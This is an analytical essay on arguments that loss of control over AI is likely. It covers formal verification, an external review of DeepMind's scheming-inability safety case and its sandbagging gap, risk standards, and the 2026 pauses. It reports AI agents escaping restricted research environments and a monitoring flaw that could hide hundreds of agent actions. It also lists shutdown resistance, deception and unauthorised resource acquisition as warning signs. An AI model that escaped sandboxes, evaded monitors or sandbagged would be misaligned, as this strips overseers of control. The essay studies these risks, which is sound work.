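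These results rule out a checker that works for *every* program, but they don't rule out proving that a particular program is safe. Engineers can design programs to make such proofs possible and refuse to run any program without one, though this means rejecting some safe programs. In 2009, for example, Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that the code of seL4, a small operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines, does what its specification requires. Undecidability is therefore no obstacle to running only proven systems. It matters more if an AI system can write and run new programs, because the proof then has to cover all of them, or the system has to wait for a new proof before running each one.

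The practical difficulties are more serious. A leading AI model has an enormous number of parameters that nobody wrote by hand. A proof also needs an exact statement of what the model must or mustn't do. "Never overload this line" is exact enough, but people would have to turn "Never help to cause a disaster" into mathematics without leaving out anything important.

Even a correct proof about a system holds only if the proof's assumptions about the world are true. A proof about a program normally assumes that computer memory keeps the values stored in it. In 2014, researchers showed that programs could change values in some memory chips by repeatedly reading neighbouring rows, an effect now known as Rowhammer. A program running on such a chip could violate a proven property even if the proof contained no errors. A world model for a broadly capable AI system would also have to include how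 people respond when the system tries to persuade them, and people are much more complex than memory chips.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that their guarantees hold relative to the world model, and they want the model to include uncertainty about itself. This helps with uncertainties that someone has identified. Engineers would have to compare the model with the world to find out whether it omits something, and that comparison has all the problems of testing. A world model is likely to leave out the unknown malfunctions that worry Stix and colleagues.

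Premise 7 therefore seems right about a highly capable AI system with broad access to the world, but it is much weaker for the components around such a system. For example, engineers might well prove that a small program between an AI agent and the power grid never passes on a command that would overload a line. The proof would hold even if the agent were misaligned or broken, as long as the program runs on sound hardware, has correct data about the lines and is the agent's only route to the grid. A collection of such proofs could exclude many specific disasters in advance, but it wouldn't prove that people will never lose control.

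### How a safety case fares under review

AI companies don't try to prove that their systems are safe forever. Some have begun to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, claiming that the model was *unable* to cause severe harm by scheming, meaning secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend.

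DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't depend on showing that the model is aligned. DeepMind argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and enough situational awareness (an understanding of its own circumstances). It then used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't have both. In the terms of *The Loss of Control Playbook*, this is an argument that the model doesn't create a state of vulnerability through scheming. It leaves open whether a catalyst will ever arrive.

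*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review in which six people from outside the company spent about a day a week on the safety case for three months. They tried to show that the system was not safe, because people who write a safety case tend to look for evidence in its favour.

They first had to work out what the case claimed. It didn't define "severe harm", so they chose their own threshold of $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths or thousands of casualties. It also left unclear whether "the model" included its tools and long-term memory, and whether "internal deployment" meant use by one research team or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. A test result that is reassuring for use by one team could be inadequate for use by the whole company.

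The reviewers then looked for counterexamples to the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and the reviewers cite an estimate of at least $2 billion in losses in the UK alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both cases, one bad change got past the ordinary checks and reached a system with a lot of access, without anyone having to hide anything.

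These examples show that ordinary checks can let through a very damaging change, though DeepMind could reply that they were accidents, and that an AI system attempting sabotage would still have to get a harmful change past people who were looking for one. The examples matter even more for premise 7, because both were pure malfunctions. The CrowdStrike failure took only a mistake in an update, and the damage exceeded the $1.4 billion threshold for bounded loss of control. An AI system with permission to send out similar updates could make the same mistake, although the CrowdStrike failure itself wasn't loss of control over AI. The safety case dealt only with scheming, so it couldn't rule this out.

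The reviewers also found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro performed poorly on the stealth tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak support for the claim that it would lack the relevant stealth in real use. DeepMind hadn't ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on tests. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues draw on other safety-critical industries to argue that behavioural tests of a system whose workings nobody understands can't provide enough assurance on their own when the stakes are this high. They would also want evidence about how the company develops and oversees its models, as regulators do in aviation.

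Another objection is that an argument from inability may be quite convincing for one model but useless for its successor. Situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth make an AI product more useful, so DeepMind has commercial reasons to improve the abilities whose absence made the model safe. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to state what evidence would show that the case no longer held.

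The reviewers showed that the published argument didn't establish that Gemini 2.5 Pro was safe, but they didn't show that the model was dangerous. They had little contact with DeepMind and couldn't tell whether the company had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research. They praised DeepMind for publishing it, noted that the company had listed some of the weaknesses itself, and said that the gaps reflected the state of the whole field. This single round of review took about four person-months and covered one kind of risk from one model.

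## What follows if safety cannot be guaranteed

If nobody can show that AI systems will stay under control, people still have to decide how to use them. Premise 8 is that people should assume such a harm will happen if they can't rule it out. Stix and colleagues base this on the precautionary principle, but the principle's usual form doesn't require that assumption.

### What the precautionary principle supports

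The precautionary principle comes from environmental policy. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. A government can therefore restrict a chemical that may be poisoning a river before anyone has proved that it is.

This rule concerns only what people do, so they can follow it even if they think they might never lose control of AI.

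Assuming the worst can even lead to bad decisions. Suppose a government can afford only one of two programmes. A prevention programme would halve the chance of an AI disaster. An emergency programme would leave the chance unchanged but reduce the damage by 40%. Prevention lowers the expected damage by more, whether the chance of disaster is 1% or 90%. But officials who assumed disaster was inevitable would see no value in prevention and choose the emergency programme.

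In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a 2026 paper for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly argue that even a 5% chance of the worst case should make loss of control a national security priority.

The usual objection to the precautionary principle is that it can forbid everything. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong version of the principle rules out every option, including doing nothing, because every option carries some risk. This applies to AI too. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement from November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", partly because AI helps to find medical treatments and defend against cyberattacks. If someone couldn't rule out a pandemic that only better AI would stop, they could use the principle to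 demand faster development.

Defenders of the principle reply that delay is the better choice when the possible harm is irreversible, because people can usually make up for a delay but can't recover from extinction. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that waiting has a value of its own when people can't undo a decision and expect to learn more by waiting.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a narrower principle in 2006. It applies only when the threat is realistic, people can't assign reliable probabilities, a cautious choice avoids an unacceptable outcome, and people care little about what they might gain by taking the risk. AI probably meets most of these conditions, but many people would dispute that there is little to gain. Delay can also cause irreversible harm, for example to patients who die before a treatment arrives.

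The appeal to irreversibility is much stronger for human extinction than for a $2 billion theft. Stix and colleagues similarly think society should avoid extinction "at high or all costs", while how much it should give up to avoid a bounded loss of control depends on how severe that loss would be. But their argument that loss of control is likely is most convincing for bounded events and least convincing for extinction, where the case for extreme caution is strongest.

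### Standards that accept some risk

Regulators in other dangerous industries limit risk without requiring it to be zero. Under European and American guidance for large aircraft, each kind of catastrophic failure should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. This limit is set with the aim that no catastrophic failure is expected during the life of an aircraft type.

Regulators derived this figure from accident records. Serious accidents had happened about once every million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. For new designs to do no worse, their systems could cause at most one such accident every ten million hours. Regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided this allowance equally among them.

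If a particular failure is exactly as likely as this limit allows, a fleet that flies 100 million hours has about a 10% chance of suffering it. If all 100 failures were that likely, the fleet could expect about ten accidents. The official aim can therefore be met only if most of the failures are much less likely than the limit allows.

Nuclear regulators also use numerical goals. Since 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has aimed to keep nearby residents' risk of prompt death from a reactor accident below 0.1% of their risk of death from all other accidents. Its benchmark for accidents that damage the reactor core is one per 10,000 years of reactor operation. If about 400 reactors worldwide only just met that benchmark, there would be one such accident about every 25 years. The benchmark for a large early release of radioactive material is ten times stricter, because the building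 around the reactor should contain most accidents.

British regulators treat some risks as too high to allow and others as low enough to need no further work. For risks in between, operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of further reductions would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

Neither flying nor nuclear power is completely safe, yet most governments allow both. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, seems to want a similar approach to AI. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, quotes him as saying that people can never reduce risks "to precisely zero" but can make them very small with the right choices. "Very small" would have to be defined as a number to work like the aviation limit, and regulators would need a way to tell whether a company had met it.

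The 1% monthly limit that Gan studied is specific, but it would allow about an 11% chance of catastrophe in a year. That is more than 1,000 times the nuclear benchmark for core damage at one reactor, and an AI catastrophe would be far worse than core damage. Even for a limit meant to last only a few years, it allows far more risk than regulators accept elsewhere.

Whatever risk threshold a society sets, tolerable-risk standards are a reasonable alternative to "never" for bounded events, but a much less satisfactory one for strict loss of control. After a plane crash, investigators find the cause and other planes keep flying. A society might similarly decide to tolerate one bounded loss of control every 50 years and learn from each, but it couldn't recover or learn from extinction.

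### Avoiding, withholding and containing

Stix and colleagues offer three options. Society can stay out of a state of vulnerability, withhold any system that seems likely to cause immediate loss of control, or keep holding off loss of control with layers of safeguards. A government could pursue all three together, though Stix and colleagues present them as alternatives.

The chapter begins by calling it implausible that society will stay out of vulnerability, because of economic and strategic pressure, but ends by describing staying out as the most robust thing society can do today. These claims seem inconsistent, but both could be true if staying out is the best option for now and unlikely to last. The chapter also describes some uses as too dangerous whatever the benefits and safeguards, such as giving an AI system direct control of nuclear weapons. A ban on a few such uses would be much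 easier to maintain than a ban on broad access in general.

Withholding dangerous systems depends on recognising them. Stix and colleagues think it will be hard or impossible to tell beforehand whether a system would immediately cause loss of control. Their claim is fair if a test has to catch every dangerous system, but a company can still withhold the ones it recognises, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Withholding also does not protect against a system that seems safe at release and fails five years later.

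Without a guarantee of safety, the remaining option is safeguards. Stix and colleagues recommend working out how things could go wrong, setting rules for acceptable uses and preparing emergency plans. Their technical recommendations are thorough testing, limits on what a system can affect, and monitoring by both people and AI. They warn that no single measure is enough. Using several means that if one fails, another can still prevent serious harm.

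In September 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, OpenAI tested some of its own safeguards by having teams of AI agents try to break out of restricted research environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found unknown software flaws and badly configured services, which let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. But OpenAI said it had found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors, so the monitoring may have worked even though the barriers failed.

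The monitoring also had weaknesses. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found several vulnerabilities during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the evaluators it had since patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Serious harm would probably require the barriers and the monitoring to be weak in the same place at the same time, and it isn't clear that they ever were.

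### Whether suspension differs from safety

Suspended loss of control is by definition certain to arrive, so nobody can observe it in advance. Suppose two towns have identical bridges, and a flood destroys one bridge in 2060 while the other town never has such a flood. An engineer who inspected both bridges in 2026 would find no difference, and it would be odd to say that one was in "suspended collapse" and the other was safe.

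If two worlds have identical AI systems and safeguards, and control fails in only one of them, in 2060, Stix and colleagues would say that loss of control had been suspended in that world all along. Nobody in either world could use this distinction to make decisions before 2060.

People can investigate why nothing has gone wrong so far. Perhaps the AI systems have had no serious malfunctions, or safeguards have stopped the ones that occurred. A system might also be quietly gathering resources. These explanations differ in ways that people could detect at the time, for instance in records of blocked actions or in unexplained use of computing power.

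Suppose two companies have each had a year without an incident. One company's safeguards stopped 200 dangerous actions, while the other's had nothing to stop. The first company had more malfunctions but also has more evidence that its safeguards work, whereas the second doesn't know how its safeguards would perform. If the 200 cases were independent, the first company could be 95% confident that its safeguards miss no more than about 1.5% of dangerous actions. But at that rate they would miss about three of the next 200, so even this record wouldn't justify confidence in another year without an incident.

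Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose tracking such evidence with seven indicators of possible loss of control, including deception, resistance to shutdown and unauthorised acquisition of resources. They combine these indicators into warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 1, the behaviour appears only in research or controlled tests. At level 3, similar incidents keep happening in real use, and at level 5, corrective measures no longer work and harm is widespread.

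This scale is more useful than asking whether loss of control is "suspended", because its levels describe what people have already seen. It would work best for the gradually growing danger that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect. A sudden malfunction could take a system from level 0 to level 5 without warning, and a system that hid its behaviour well could be rated too low.

The advice to "maintain suspension" therefore makes sense only as advice to keep the risk low and watch for signs that it is rising.

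### How far restraint went in 2026

Stix and colleagues called it implausible that society would stay out of a state of vulnerability. At the time, no leading AI company had recently given up much by stopping major work for safety reasons, but two have since done so.

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. It reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that some of OpenAI's largest planned training runs were still on hold in mid-August, while smaller ones continued.

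OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in September. It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, with internet access blocked and security tightened. It announced this on 23 October.

Anthropic then slowed down although no incident had forced it to. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the first stage in which a model learns from data, from November until at least January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes him as saying that the company wanted better alignment and protection against theft of the model. After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using it in research to make future models more capable.

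Pressure to slow AI development had been growing for months. The Straits Times' *Are we losing control of AI?* reports that more than 1,000 employees of the major AI companies signed a petition in late July asking for a way to slow it. In September, Amodei called for companies to pace their work but did not want a moratorium. Altman supported shared safety standards, while President Trump rejected new guardrails.

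By early December, OpenAI had been training its leading models again for two months, but Anthropic's delay was still in effect. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety-related work and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its security by January. Smaller research projects are continuing during the delay.

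These decisions show that companies can resist competitive pressure for a time. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI described its September pause as having a "real competitive cost" and didn't know whether rivals were following comparable standards. Anthropic announced its delay 11 days after listing its shares, when new investors might have preferred news of faster growth.

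But the pauses were short. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, asked AI companies to stop training more powerful systems for six months, but development continued. Anthropic's delay has so far lasted a quarter as long and applies to one company. Releases have also continued, and Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), a Chinese report on the two companies' calls to slow down, includes a 6 November headline about OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Cyber, with a "critical" cybersecurity rating.

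The pauses also did little to limit access. Delaying the next model only postpones an increase in capability, and customers can meanwhile connect existing models to more tools. OpenAI did restrict access when it cut its research environments off from the internet, and Anthropic keeps each new model out of one high-stakes use for 14 days, but neither rule covers what customers do.

Competition makes it hard for one company to delay for long on its own. Amodei wrote that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and that their models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A company with a three-month lead would lose almost half of it by delaying six weeks. If it stopped for good, its rivals would soon build what it had declined to, and society would become vulnerable only slightly later.

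Amodei draws a similar conclusion and wants Congress to make safety rules compulsory. Some members have proposed laws that roughly match the options Stix and colleagues describe. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to pause advanced development until a regulator sets limits, and to permanently ban AI that surpasses human intelligence. Their proposal is an attempt to avoid becoming vulnerable. A bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require developers to keep the ability to switch their models off, which is a safeguard for a society that is already vulnerable. According to Lotz, however, most regulation still came from the states at the end of November.

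OpenAI's own proposal is in between. OpenAI wants to limit how much smarter than people AI may become, and to raise the limits as safety improves and people become more capable. According to NDTV Profit, one reason is that even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control, which contradicts premise 1 of the argument. The limits would keep society out of the most dangerous situations at first, but not forever, because OpenAI intends to raise them.

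On this evidence, Stix and colleagues were too pessimistic if they meant that companies would never slow down. But they seem right that voluntary restraint is unlikely to permanently keep capable systems from having broad access. A law might, but it would have to apply in every country that could build such systems and survive every change of government.

### The doomed climber

If failure were certain, some safety measures might do more harm than good. In the paper *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne illustrate this with a rock climber who is sure to fall. When she is four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. It is kinder to refuse, because the chalk will help her climb higher before she falls, and she may then die rather than break an ankle.

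Their argument about AI has four premises:

- People are sure that a safety failure will occur.
- The more powerful AI is expected to be at its first failure, the worse people should expect the world to be.
- Safety measures increase the expected power of AI at its first failure.
- People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

Together, these premises imply that people shouldn't make AI safer. They require certainty that the climber will fall, but not about how bad the fall will be. There might be spikes or pillows under her, so a high fall could turn out better than a low one, as long as high falls are worse on average.

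Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne present this as a puzzle, in which reasoning that looks sound leads to a conclusion that is hard to believe. The argument applies only to safety measures that help a technology become more dangerous, which sterilising a scalpel doesn't do. They discuss three kinds of reply.

Optimists deny that failure is certain, because safety might improve faster than danger grows. Making disasters rarer isn't enough, because AI systems would be more powerful by the time the next one came. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne doubt that safety can improve fast enough, because of three barriers: fallible bottlenecks, the difficulty of perfection and random fluctuation. As the earlier arithmetic showed, these barriers make lasting safety harder but don't rule it out.

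Holists object to judging everything by the first failure. Suppose a terrorist is going to attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. Saving it is obviously right, even though the first successful attack would then hit the town, which is much worse than hitting the village. Other holists argue that people will learn from a serious failure, or that AI will do enough good to outweigh a final catastrophe.

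Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne answer that if safety measures make one climb worse, they make every later climb worse too. They think the benefits of AI are too speculative to bet on. As for the terrorist, they say nobody can be completely sure of a final AI catastrophe, since a superintelligent system might ignore people. This doesn't contradict their first premise, because they count any event that kills 10,000 people as a failure. But it raises the question of why they are so sure of the smaller disaster if they are unsure of the larger one.

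Their answer about repeated climbs also depends on a climber having to start again from the ground after a fall, which may have no equivalent in AI. An AI company keeps its models and its knowledge after a failure. OpenAI resumed training 11 days after its September pause began, close to where it had stopped. A disaster that killed 10,000 people would presumably cause a much longer interruption, but if development then continued, the early failure wouldn't have prevented the later one.

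Mitigators accept that AI safety measures will fail, and try to limit the damage and recover from it. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne reply that damage is easier to cause than to repair, just as throwing a stone into a pond is easier than smoothing out the ripples. Mitigation can also raise the average damage by changing when failures happen. Suppose the damage from a failure equals the square of the number of years before it, so a failure in year 10 does 100 units of damage. If mitigation made failure equally likely in year 5 or year 15, the average time to failure would still be ten years, but the average damage would rise to 125 units.

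They do allow an exception for measures that both prevent falls and soften them. Handles fixed to the rock would help the climber get higher, and she could also grab one on the way down. Many AI safeguards may be like this. For example, a limit on how much money an agent can spend prevents some thefts and reduces the size of others.

The argument changes if failure is not certain. Suppose that without a safety measure, AI will soon fail and kill 10,000 people, after which development stops. With the measure, any failure will come later and kill a million. If the later failure is certain, the measure raises expected deaths from 10,000 to a million. But if the measure has more than a 99% chance of preventing failure forever, it lowers expected deaths. At 99.5%, for example, they fall to 5,000.

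A critic could fairly reply that 99% is a demanding requirement. If the later failure would kill all eight billion people, the remaining chance of failure would have to be below about one in 800,000. So the argument can still have some force without certainty, but only for someone who can estimate these probabilities and believes that an early disaster would end the danger, and nobody has good estimates of either.

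In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix and colleagues argue that lasting safety is improbable and that nobody can prove it, but neither claim makes failure certain. They also set a much lower threshold for loss of control than Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne set for failure. A theft of $2 billion that killed nobody would count as loss of control but not as failure.

Premise 8 would give people that certainty only if they took it literally and planned as though loss of control were sure to happen. They might then have reason to reject the safeguards that Stix and colleagues recommend, because these would only delay the failure until AI was more powerful. The chapter ends with weaker advice, which is to act as if loss of control *could* happen. This avoids the problem because a safeguard may then prevent the failure altogether.
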